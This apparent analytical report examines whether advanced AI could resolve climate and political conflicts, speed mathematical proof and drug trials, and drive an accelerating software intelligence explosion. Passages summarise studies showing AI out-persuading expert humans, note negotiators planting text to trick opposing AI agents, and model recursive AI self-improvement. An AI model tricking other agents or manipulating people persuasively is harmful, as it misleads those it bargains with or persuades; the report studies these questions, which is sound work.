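The prisoner's dilemma appears in climate policy because each country pays for its own cuts while the whole world shares the benefit. Suppose cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide prevents £100 of damage worldwide, including £5 of damage to the country that makes the cut. If the cut costs £50, it benefits the world overall but leaves that country £45 worse off, so governments need a treaty. If better technology lowers the cost to £4, the country will make the cut without a treaty.

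Treaties on their own achieved little. In the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, rich countries promised to reduce their emissions, but the United States never ratified it and Canada withdrew without penalty. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than half between 1997 and 2024.

Meanwhile clean energy became much cheaper, and many buyers chose it simply because they wanted cheap electricity. The International Renewable Energy Agency found that the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell by 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023. Battery packs cost more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and $115 in 2024, according to the research company BloombergNEF. The think tank Ember reported that solar and wind power grew faster than the world's demand for electricity in the first half of 2025.

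This is the best reply to the claim that political problems require political solutions. Engineers reduced what governments had to give up to cooperate, until governments wanted much of that cooperation for selfish reasons.

Politics still played a large part in the fall in solar panel prices. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity from 2000, when hardly anyone would have bought panels otherwise, and China later supported the factories that made them cheap. A superintelligence could shorten this process by designing better panels at the start, but somebody would still have to build the factories.

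Technology has not removed every conflict over climate. Owners of coal mines and oil fields lose money when clean power replaces their fuel, so they have a reason to resist it. Making cement without emissions is still expensive. New technology can also create disputes. One proposal is to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which a single rich country could probably afford. Governments would then have to decide who sets the world's temperature, and Russia and India might want different temperatures.

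### AI as a mediator

AI might help with disagreements more directly, by finding words that both sides can accept. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with more than 5,000 participants in Britain in a 2024 study in *Science*. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach agreement through fair discussion.

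Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as immigration or the minimum wage. A language model wrote several statements meant to express the group's common ground, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings to choose a statement by simulated election. Members then criticised that statement, and the AI revised it.

Participants preferred the AI's statement to one by a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and the AI's mediation left the groups less divided. The revised statements also took account of minority objections. But 56 per cent is a small advantage, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Participants also didn't have to give anything up, and it is much easier for five strangers to endorse a sentence about the minimum wage than for an employer and a union to agree on next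 year's pay.

Bowling Green, Kentucky, tried something similar on a larger scale in 2025. Nearly 8,000 residents voted online on one another's ideas for the city's future, and an AI tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw summarised the results. More than 2,000 ideas had the support of at least 80 per cent of those who voted on them. This suggests that people often agree more than they realise, though residents did not have to say which ideas they would drop to pay for the others.

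People also have to accept the mediator. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 people in Germany and found that they were less willing to join a discussion run by AI and expected it to be worse. Those attitudes may change as AI becomes more familiar, but an AI mediator can do little if one side refuses to use it, however good its drafts are.

### AI as a persuader

A superintelligence could also try to change what people want. According to *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, there is no good reason to assume that an AI's fluency with language will lead to social skill. Evidence on persuasion now weakens that objection.

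*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The experiments compared AI systems with ordinary people, professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even though the experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, had hours of live practice, and could earn a £1,000 bonus.

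In a follow-up, the experts practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said at important moments, but the AI still won. The coached experts could tie only when the AI had to reply at human speed and write messages of human length. The researchers concluded that the AI's advantage came from supplying more information more quickly. As in forecasting, AI seems to have gained more from speed than from better judgement.

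The result does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, because changing someone's opinion in a conversation is much easier. It also does not show that AI could have ended the boycott in Kano, because the participants had agreed to talk to a stranger and parents who suspect a plot can refuse to. In a lasting conflict, each side would probably have its own persuader, and much of the effect might cancel out.

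Persuasion can do good. Thomas Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that a conversation with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. But a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, found that the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. A government or company that cared only about winning would have little reason to choose a more accurate but less persuasive AI.

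### Agents that bargain on people's behalf

Another proposal would give everyone an AI agent to negotiate for them, without trying to change what they want. Seb Krier, who works at Google DeepMind, set it out in 2025 in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. The name refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people can resolve many conflicts by bargaining if bargaining costs nothing and everyone's legal rights are clear.

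Suppose a builder would gain £300 by working through one night, and each of forty neighbours would accept £5 to put up with the noise. The builder could pay them £200 and leave the group £100 better off. But if each conversation took £3 worth of somebody's time, the talks would cost £120, more than the deal would gain, so it wouldn't happen. AI agents could negotiate it for a few pence. Krier hopes that millions of small bargains like this would replace many crude rules, such as complete bans on night work.

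The agents would still face the earlier obstacles. A neighbour's agent that knows the builder is in a hurry may claim that its owner needs £50. If all forty neighbours have to consent, a few exaggerated claims can ruin the deal. The neighbours get paid only if the law gives them a right to quiet. If it gives the builder a right to make noise, they have to pay him for quiet, which is harder for those with little money.

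AI agents might overcome distrust in a way that people cannot. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that two computer programs can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once if each can read the other's code. Each program contains the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to me, and otherwise cheat". Anyone who changes their own program to cheat also loses the other's cooperation. But nobody can yet read a large neural network well enough to know what it will do, and its owner might replace it after others have inspected it.

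Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT ran a competition in which AI agents, following instructions written by participants, took part in more than 180,000 negotiations. Warm agents did better overall, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some participants used text designed to trick the other side's agent. If rich people can buy better agents, AI bargaining could therefore produce more deals but also more unequal ones.

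### Whose problems would it solve?

The ability to understand people, find their weak points and predict their next move would help a dictator as well as a peacemaker. *The hard problems for superintelligence* warns that AI may be used to benefit its owner at everyone else's expense, so we have to ask whose problems it will solve. A dictator who used AI to persuade some opponents and watch the rest would end many conflicts, but might also make his rule permanent.

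The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu raised a similar question about AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. He asks which humans people mean when they call such a system "misaligned with human objectives". Gans (2026), in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, agrees that the question matters. In machine learning, a person always chooses the system's goal, so the choices of a few people in AI companies affect everyone who uses it.

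The two economists disagree about what to do. Acemoglu would confine AI to safe areas and treat it more like a laboratory-made germ than an ordinary tool. Gans replies that this would stop useful experiments and leave the remaining ones to a small group. He expects us to learn to manage AI's distortions as they appear, because we have learned to manage people's. His comparison is weaker for a superintelligence, which would be far more capable than the people and institutions that have to restrain it.

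Acemoglu also argues that if AI will shape everyone's future, democratic institutions should decide its direction. He is unconvinced by much of the usual case for leaving it to experts, which includes political polarisation, the difficulty of the subject, and the hope that competition and enlightened company leaders will be enough. He thinks big challenges sometimes bring societies together. But voters would be deciding while the people with the most to gain from the result had access to AI systems that can out-argue champion debaters.

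## What mathematics and medicine show about the need for experiments

The four views differ most over how much intelligence can achieve when it has to wait for experiments. Mathematics and medicine make a useful comparison because AI is strong in both, but their results need different kinds of checking. A mathematician can check a proof by reasoning alone, whereas a doctor has to test a new drug on patients.

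### What AI proved in 2026

In July one of Anthropic's models disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. The conjecture is about rules that turn one set of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One such rule replaces (x, y) with (x, y + x²), and subtracting x² undoes it. The conjecture held that if such a rule stretches small areas or volumes by the same factor everywhere, another such rule can undo it. To disprove this, the model only had to find one rule that meets the condition but sends two different points to the same place. A computer can check both properties with routine algebra. Understanding why the counterexample exists is harder, and Noahpinion reports that even Terence Tao turned to AI for help.

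In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, OpenAI's agents resolved a "forced" version, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem accepts a breakdown under a smooth outside force as an answer, but this would not settle whether the equations can break down without one. In December Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still referred to "claims" that the problem had been settled.

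Mynet's *Türk matematikçi Levent Alpöge, 167 yıllık Riemann hipotezini çözdüğünü duyurdu* reports that the effort used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, equivalent to one agent working for about a hundred years. Mathematics suits this approach because the agents don't have to wait for anything outside the computer.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, and that an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and it revised fourteen others. OpenAI released about half the results without full verification, according to a company representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722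 papers on 372 math problems*.

Around 45 per cent of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with such code, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary, and OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more.

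OpenAI also chose which results to publish, and outsiders cannot run the model. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set should allow fairer comparisons. AI systems attempt its 68 open problems on a fixed budget, so a company cannot leave out its failures or do better by spending more.

The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had worked on it with Claude for just under six weeks, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). A month earlier, Tao had suggested that people and AI might prove it by 2050. Alpöge chose the general approach, and Claude then made advances involving some mathematics that he had not fully mastered. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* notes that he has not revealed his prompts or his computing budget, so it is unclear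 how much each of them contributed.

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had accepted it. Wang's post came a day later, so the objection that nobody had verified the proof now holds only if verifying it means a human understanding it.

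The proof also bears on one of OpenAI's October claims. The Riemann hypothesis says that the important zeros of a certain function all lie on a line where one coordinate equals ½. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a weaker claim among the manuscripts, that none of these zeros has that coordinate above 7/8. If Alpöge's proof is right, the weaker claim is also true, even if OpenAI's argument for it contains a mistake.

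Mathematicians are still some way from understanding the Riemann proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide, reduces the argument to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page account of the central argument. Two days later the Clay Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, called the announcement historic but expected the path to human understanding to be "arduous". It has not decided whether to award the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

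### What it costs to check a proof

Long proofs used to take a lot of work to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that the way greengrocers stack oranges is the densest possible. Twelve referees worked on it for about four years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. Hales then set out to check it with software, and he and his colleagues finished in 2014.

Most of that time went on translating the proof into a form that software could read. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) gives an example from computing. Engineers spent about ten times as long proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, works correctly as they did designing and writing it.

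AI now does the translation, so the process mainly requires computing. Compiling the Riemann proof took 21 hours on a powerful server, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one program then checked the compiled result in 3 minutes 15 seconds. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, which an ordinary 12-core machine can compile in one or two hours.

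People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they care about. Xena gives an example of two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. This check was easy for the Riemann hypothesis, because experts had already written and vetted the statement in Lean's standard library. For a result with many new definitions, someone may have to read thousands of lines to find out which theorem the code states.

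The checking software can also contain mistakes. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in bugs found in Lean's checkers in 2026, because AI had become very good at finding them. Breitner wrote a new checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and it was among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

Software does not check whether an idea is new. In August OpenAI published ten results and estimated that finding them all would cost about $2,000 in computing, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Scientific American reported that experts then went through nearly 250 pages and found that two of the most exciting results used earlier ideas without proper credit. Finding proofs has become so cheap that the scarce resource is now the time of people who can read them.

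AI can still make rapid progress in mathematics, since even a 21-hour compilation could run more than 1,200 times in the roughly three years a large drug trial takes.

### From a target to an approved drug

Developers of a new drug usually start with a target, often a protein whose activity they hope to change. The table gives rough averages for the steps that follow. The first four rows come from estimates that Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly published in 2010, and the last four from the trade association BIO's count of trials between 2011 and 2020.

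| Stage | Years | Share that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that act on the target | 1.0 | 20% |
| Pick out the most promising ones | 1.5 | 25% |
| Improve them | 2.0 | 15% |
| Test safety in cells and animals | 1.0 | 31% |
| Phase 1: safety in a few dozen people | 2.3 | 48% |
| Phase 2: first test of whether it works in patients | 3.6 | 71% |
| Phase 3: comparison in hundreds or thousands of patients | 3.3 | 42% |
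| Regulator's review | 1.3 | 9% |

Developing a new drug takes about 16 years, and only about one project in 36 succeeds. Even if AI could complete all the laboratory stages instantly, development would still take 10.5 years, so it would be only about one and a half times as fast.

Better predictions of which drugs will fail could achieve more. At these rates, about 8 per cent of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach patients. If AI could select only drugs that would succeed, the same number entering trials would produce nearly thirteen times as many approvals, though many more would have to go through the expensive late phases. Each drug would still take 10.5 years. Amodei's forecast of a tenfold acceleration in biology should therefore be judged separately for the number of new drugs and the time each one takes. The number could rise greatly even if trials stay slow, but someone who is ill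 today would wait just as long for the first of the new drugs. Researchers who need the result of one trial to design the next treatment would also have to wait.

Perfect selection is a long way off. Richard Harrison found that about half of the failures in phases 2 and 3 between 2013 and 2015 happened because the drug did not work well enough, and about a quarter because of safety. Many of these drugs affected their target as intended, but this did not help the patient. Jones describes how researchers have to get many things right to develop a cancer drug. They have to identify the mutation that drives the cancer, work out the shape of the resulting protein, and find out how chemical changes after the protein forms affect what it does in the cell. They then need a compound that blocks the protein without doing too much harm elsewhere. AI is very good at predicting protein shapes, but that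 is only one of these steps.

Some drug failures are predictable with the right data. Eric Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. For example, if people born with a less active version of a protein rarely have heart attacks, a drug that blocks the protein has a better chance of preventing them. AI could search for such links much more thoroughly than people do, but it would still rely on natural experiments, in which people are born with different versions of a gene.

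### The Covid-19 vaccines

The Covid-19 vaccines show that faster design can save little time when design is already fast. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the American National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design two days later. The table gives the timeline of Moderna's vaccine until the American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), authorised it for emergency use.

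| Dates in 2020 | What happened | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 January | Design | 2 |
| 13 January–16 March | Manufacture of the first doses, laboratory tests and permission for a trial | 63 |
| 16 March–27 July | Early trials and preparation for phase 3 | 133 |
| 27 July–30 November | Phase 3 up to the final analysis | 126 |
| 30 November–18 December | Regulator's review | 18 |

Design took less than 1 per cent of the time, so even a superintelligence that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved only two days. A much better designer might have produced a vaccine that was easier to manufacture, but that vaccine would still have needed testing. The two-day design also depended on many years of earlier experiments. Researchers had already learned how to deliver messenger RNA into cells and how to hold the spike protein of related coronaviruses in the shape that the immune system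 needs to recognise.

Phase 3 ended when enough volunteers had caught Covid-19. Of about 30,000 people, 196 fell ill, 185 of whom had received the placebo and 11 the vaccine. If the infection had been ten times rarer, the trial would have needed roughly ten times as long, or ten times as many people, to produce as many cases. Researchers could have saved some of this time by deliberately infecting volunteers, as a British team did in 2021 to study the disease. Whether to take that risk is mostly an ethical question that more intelligence would not have settled.

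But the same timeline is encouraging for people who expect AI to speed up medicine. Human trials and review took about nine months instead of the usual ten years, with very little help from AI. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, companies overlapped stages that normally follow one another, and regulators reviewed results as they arrived. Much of the usual delay therefore comes from funding and organisation. However, vaccines against a common infection are unusually easy to test, because people fall ill within weeks, and the difference between the vaccinated and placebo groups was very large.

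### Drugs designed with AI

Rentosertib, from the company Insilico Medicine, is probably the best-known test of AI in drug discovery because AI helped to choose the target as well as the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico says it went from a new target to a candidate drug in about 18 months, compared with the 4.5 years that the first three stages in the table above normally take. Saving three years would cut the usual 16 years to 13 if nothing else changed.

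In 2025 Insilico and its partners published a phase 2 trial with 71 patients in China. After twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is promising, because lungs normally get worse in this disease. But the two groups had only 18 and 17 patients, the margins of error overlapped, and trials in this disease usually follow patients for a year.

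Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has got further. Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with software from Schrödinger that combines physics simulations with machine learning, and Takeda later bought the drug. In December 2025 Takeda reported that it had succeeded in phase 3 trials. This is weaker evidence for AI than it looks, because another company's drug had already shown that the target was a good one. The software helped chemists design a better molecule for that target, which is easier than choosing the target.

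Other AI drug projects have failed when tested in patients, as drug projects often do. Recursion used AI to find a drug for a disorder of the brain's blood vessels, and reported encouraging signs in scans after a year of treatment. In May 2025 it dropped the drug because longer follow-up had not confirmed those signs.

Individual drugs are weak evidence of AI's success rate, so Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the drugs discovered with AI that had completed trials by the end of 2023. In phase 1, 21 of 24 had succeeded, far above the usual 52 per cent. In phase 2, four of ten had succeeded, against a usual rate of 29 per cent. Ten ordinary drugs would do at least that well about a third of the time, so the phase 2 result could easily be luck. Together, the results are what we would expect if AI were already good at designing safe molecules but not much better than people at knowing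 what will cure a disease. But the count is small and getting old, and most of these drugs came from AI far weaker than today's.

The most prominent claim about newer AI in biology is in dispute. In September 2026, according to Reuters, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, much of what looked like a discovery by reasoning depended on years of laboratory work. Credit for a discovery in biology is also harder to settle than the correctness of a mathematical proof, because no program can work out which step in a long investigation mattered most.

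### Which delays could AI remove?

Some drug trials take a long time because the disease progresses slowly. Lecanemab, a drug for early Alzheimer's disease, slowed patients' decline by 27 per cent over 18 months, a difference of less than half a point on an 18-point scale. The benefit would have been even harder to detect in a shorter trial, because patients would have declined less.

Researchers can partly make up for a short trial by including more people. The number of patients needed is proportional to

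1 / (size of the effect)²

If a drug's effect grows steadily and patients' results vary as much in a short trial as in a long one, halving the length of a trial halves the effect and quadruples the number of patients needed to detect it. The 18-month lecanemab trial had 1,795 patients. A three-month version, one sixth as long, would have needed 36 times as many, or about 65,000.

Larger trials do not reveal harm any sooner when it takes years to appear. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women the hormone DES to prevent miscarriages. Around 1970, they discovered that it had caused a rare cancer in some of the women's daughters, who by then were teenagers or young adults.

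Recruitment causes many other delays. The lecanemab trial spent two years finding its patients, longer than it spent treating any of them. Researchers screened nearly 6,000 people and rejected most. AI that searched medical records for suitable patients might save much of this time, if hospitals shared the records and patients agreed to take part.

Britain's RECOVERY trial shows how much good organisation can speed up medical research. It enrolled its first Covid-19 patient in March 2020, nine days after its leaders drafted the plan. By June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The trial used ordinary hospital staff and measured simply whether patients were alive after 28 days. None of this required greater intelligence, which suggests that trials are often slow because nobody has had enough reason to make them fast.

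Better prediction could shorten trials through surrogate measures, which stand in for the result that patients care about. Doctors testing HIV drugs measure the amount of virus in the blood, so they no longer have to wait to see who develops AIDS. AI might find surrogates for other slow diseases, such as a pattern of blood proteins that shows within weeks whether an Alzheimer's drug is working.

Surrogates can also mislead. Pfizer's torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol by 72 per cent and lowered "bad" cholesterol by 25 per cent, which should have prevented heart attacks. In a trial of about 15,000 people, 93 of those who took it died, compared with 59 of those who did not, and Pfizer stopped the trial in 2006. As with the cell test for ageing drugs, someone has to check a new surrogate against the real outcome at least once.

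Simulated patients can already reduce the number of real patients a clinical trial needs. Before the trial starts, an AI model can use each patient's history to predict how that person would do without the drug. Researchers compare each patient's outcome with the prediction, which removes some of the random variation. If the correlation between predictions and outcomes is c, the number of patients needed falls by a fraction c². A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number by 25 per cent, and one of 0.9 would reduce it by 81 per cent. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind for some trials. Real patients must still take the drug, because the model predicts only what would happen without it.

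### Could simulations replace trials?

People who think AI could largely replace trials can point to cases where regulators already do without them. Manufacturers change the strains in flu vaccines most years without a new trial of whether the vaccine prevents illness. In 2008 the FDA accepted a computer simulation of people with type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests for software that controls insulin pumps. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a gene-editing therapy that researchers had designed for his mutation in about six months. The researchers tested it in cells, mice and monkeys, but an ordinary trial was impossible because he was the only patient.

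In each case scientists understood the biology well enough to predict what a small change would do. The best argument for replacing trials is that a superintelligence could extend this understanding to much more of the body. It could combine genetic data, medical records and the results of millions of automated experiments on human cells. With enough of this data, it might predict the effects of a new cancer drug as reliably as scientists predict those of next year's flu vaccine.

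Even if AI can't replace trials, it could make many of them much smaller. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. By the formula above, a trial of a drug with five times the effect of lecanemab would need about 72 patients instead of 1,795. One very effective drug is imatinib, which treats a form of leukaemia. In an early trial, 53 of 54 patients on the higher doses returned to normal blood counts, and the FDA approved the drug in 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it. But this fast trial came after four decades of slower research that followed the discovery of the chromosome abnormality behind the disease in 1960.

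The best counterargument is that the exceptions are all small steps from something doctors had already tested in people. Nobody could have correctly simulated the effects of torcetrapib in 2006, because nobody knew enough about what else it did in the body. A superintelligence would have the same difficulty wherever the necessary measurements don't exist. It could order new experiments on cells and animals, but these often miss what happens in a whole person over several years.

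Rare side effects are particularly hard to detect. If n people take a drug and none has a certain reaction, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. A trial with 3,000 people on the drug can therefore rule out a reaction that affects more than one person in 1,000, but AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine caused dangerous blood clots in roughly one person in 50,000 to 100,000. Doctors discovered this after millions of people had received the vaccine. A simulator could warn of such a reaction only if someone had already understood its cause.

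People would also need a reason to trust the simulator. Mathematicians don't have to trust Claude, because other software can check each proof it writes, but no such check exists for a prediction about a drug, so regulators would have to judge the simulator by its record. By the same formula, it would have to predict about 300 trials correctly in a row before they could be 95 per cent confident that it was wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. Companies finish at least several hundred late-stage trials a year, so an excellent simulator might achieve this within a year or two. However, most of those trials would involve familiar kinds of drug, and success with them would not guarantee success with the first drug of a new kind.

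Trials are therefore likely to disappear first for small changes to treatments that doctors already understand. Trials of new kinds of drug will probably get smaller and faster rather than disappear, at least until simulators have a long record of predicting correctly how such drugs perform. Trials will be hardest to replace for diseases that develop slowly. A trial of whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease in healthy sixty-year-olds might take ten years, so checking even one of a simulator's predictions could take that long.

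## Whether better AI makes AI research accelerate by itself

Research on AI software involves little of the waiting that slows medical research. A researcher with an idea for training a model writes some code, runs it and often has an answer within hours or days. If intelligence can speed up any experimental field, it should speed up this one. Progress here also makes more intelligence available to every other field. Better AI adds to research effort, but improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on which effect is stronger.

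### Research effort against harder ideas

Most recent work on the question adapts a model that the economist Charles Jones (not the Benjamin Jones of earlier sections) published in 1995. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, a company needs half as much computation for the same capability. Let R be research effort. Then

rate of change of A = k × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the percentage growth rate of A under a team of fixed size halves each time A quadruples.

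While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI supplies the labour, a doubling of A lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R grows in proportion to A. The equation becomes

rate of change of A = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the growth equation from the start of the report with p = 1 + λ − β. The return to research, r, equals λ/β. Both p and r exceed 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, but their values usually differ, so estimates of r can't be compared directly with Ord's figures for p.

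Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months. If β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last, so the eleventh takes three months. If β is 0.75, then r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11 per cent more time, so the eleventh takes 17 months. A moderate difference in how fast ideas get harder to find therefore determines whether growth in A speeds up or slows down.

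### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by counting how many times a technology's performance doubled for each doubling of research effort. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues did this for several industries in 2020. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 22 times, while research effort grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings. That gives an r of about 5. For the American economy as a whole, their estimates imply an r of only about a third.

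With a fixed number of researchers, percentage growth would have slowed over time in both cases. Chip density kept growing exponentially only because companies hired more researchers. But an r of 5 means that if better chips had supplied those extra researchers, progress would have accelerated.

Software is more relevant to this question. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software. They found about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program whose developers keep unusually good records. Most of their other estimates were above 1, but with wide margins of error.

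In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude from such evidence that feedback from AI research could overcome diminishing returns, even with no additional chips. In a follow-up for Forethought, Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate this feedback loop with fixed computing power, using values of r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2. Across those values, the outcomes range from a rapid explosion to a fairly quick fizzle.

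For language models, Cunningham and colleagues set r to exactly 1, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. Both figures are uncertain. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains at the largest companies range from 2.5-fold to tenfold, depending partly on whether they cover only the first stage of training or everything that improves the finished model. If effort tripled each year, those gains imply an r between 0.8 and 2.1.

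Historical estimates would also be limited even with better records, because they describe what happened as companies added human researchers and chips together. Copies of an AI that could replace those researchers might duplicate each other's work more than humans do, because they think alike, or less, because they can share everything they learn.

Even if r is below 1 for software, software and chips might accelerate together. Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues (2026) extended the model to several technologies that improve one another. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.7 per cent and chip research by 0.4 per cent, while a 1 per cent improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.7 per cent and software research by 0.4 per cent. Neither technology could sustain an acceleration alone, but if both improve by 1 per cent, research on each speeds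 up by 1.1 per cent, which is enough to sustain one. The same mathematics can include feedback through the whole economy, though chip factories and power stations take years to build.

### Do AI researchers need more chips?

Most of these calculations count research effort as labour. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and better software does not increase the number of chips. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs, and most of the rest for experiments and other preparatory work. If a million AI systems doing research had to share today's chips, they might spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

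Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that a leading company's computing power grows about 3.7-fold a year, its staff about 2.3-fold and the efficiency of its software threefold. If computing accounts for two thirds of research effort and labour for one third, those growth rates give an r of about 0.96 when both inputs grow. If AI doubles the labour but the chips stay fixed, research effort rises by only 26 per cent, because 2 to the power one third is 1.26. The effective r then falls by about two thirds to 0.32, far below the level needed for acceleration.

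The calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing. A higher elasticity would make acceleration more likely, and a lower one would cap research effort.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between staff and chips, using data from four AI companies on how their mix of the two changed as relative prices changed. Their first estimate was about 2.6, which would make chips a weak constraint. The estimate fell to roughly zero, which would make chips a very strong constraint, when they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, so that a company needs ever more chips to run the same number of tests. Data from four companies could not show whether that assumption is right.

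Eth and Davidson think there are ways around the shortage. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for experiments as well as for finished models, so the same chips can run more tests each year. Researchers can test ideas on small models first and scale up only the most promising. In a software-only explosion, the largest training run would stop growing because the number of chips is fixed, so the size of a useful experiment might stop growing too.

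The weak point in this reply is that the value of some ideas becomes clear only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that between 2012 and 2023 algorithms improved much faster for the largest models than for small ones. If that pattern is general, some of the apparent progress in software depends on growth in computing and would slow without it. Small experiments would also miss some of the best ideas.

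An experiment inside a company could settle much of this. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose a cheaper alternative, in which managers estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. No company has published results from either.

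### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave human intelligence far behind. He thinks the burden of proof lies with its defenders, and that such an extraordinary claim needs far better support than they have given. He points out that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow component can hold back a whole system, that computing has physical limits, and that performance usually rises much more slowly than the resources behind it.

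The model above already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β. Thorstad's argument would need to show that they get harder fast enough to outweigh the extra research effort. Chip research doesn't show this. Effort there had to rise 18-fold to keep density growing at the same rate, but the same figures give an r of 5. Whether slow components hold back AI research depends on the elasticity that Whitfill and Wu could not determine. Physical limits mean only that an acceleration must end eventually.

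Thorstad's point about performance is harder to answer. The model treats doubled efficiency as doubled labour, but companies want better AI as well as more of it, and exponential growth in efficiency might bring only slow growth in ability. The reply is that r can be above 1 without any growth in ability, because extra copies of an AI that already matches human researchers would be enough. But this reply works only once such an AI exists. Until then, acceleration depends on how much more research a slightly better AI makes possible.

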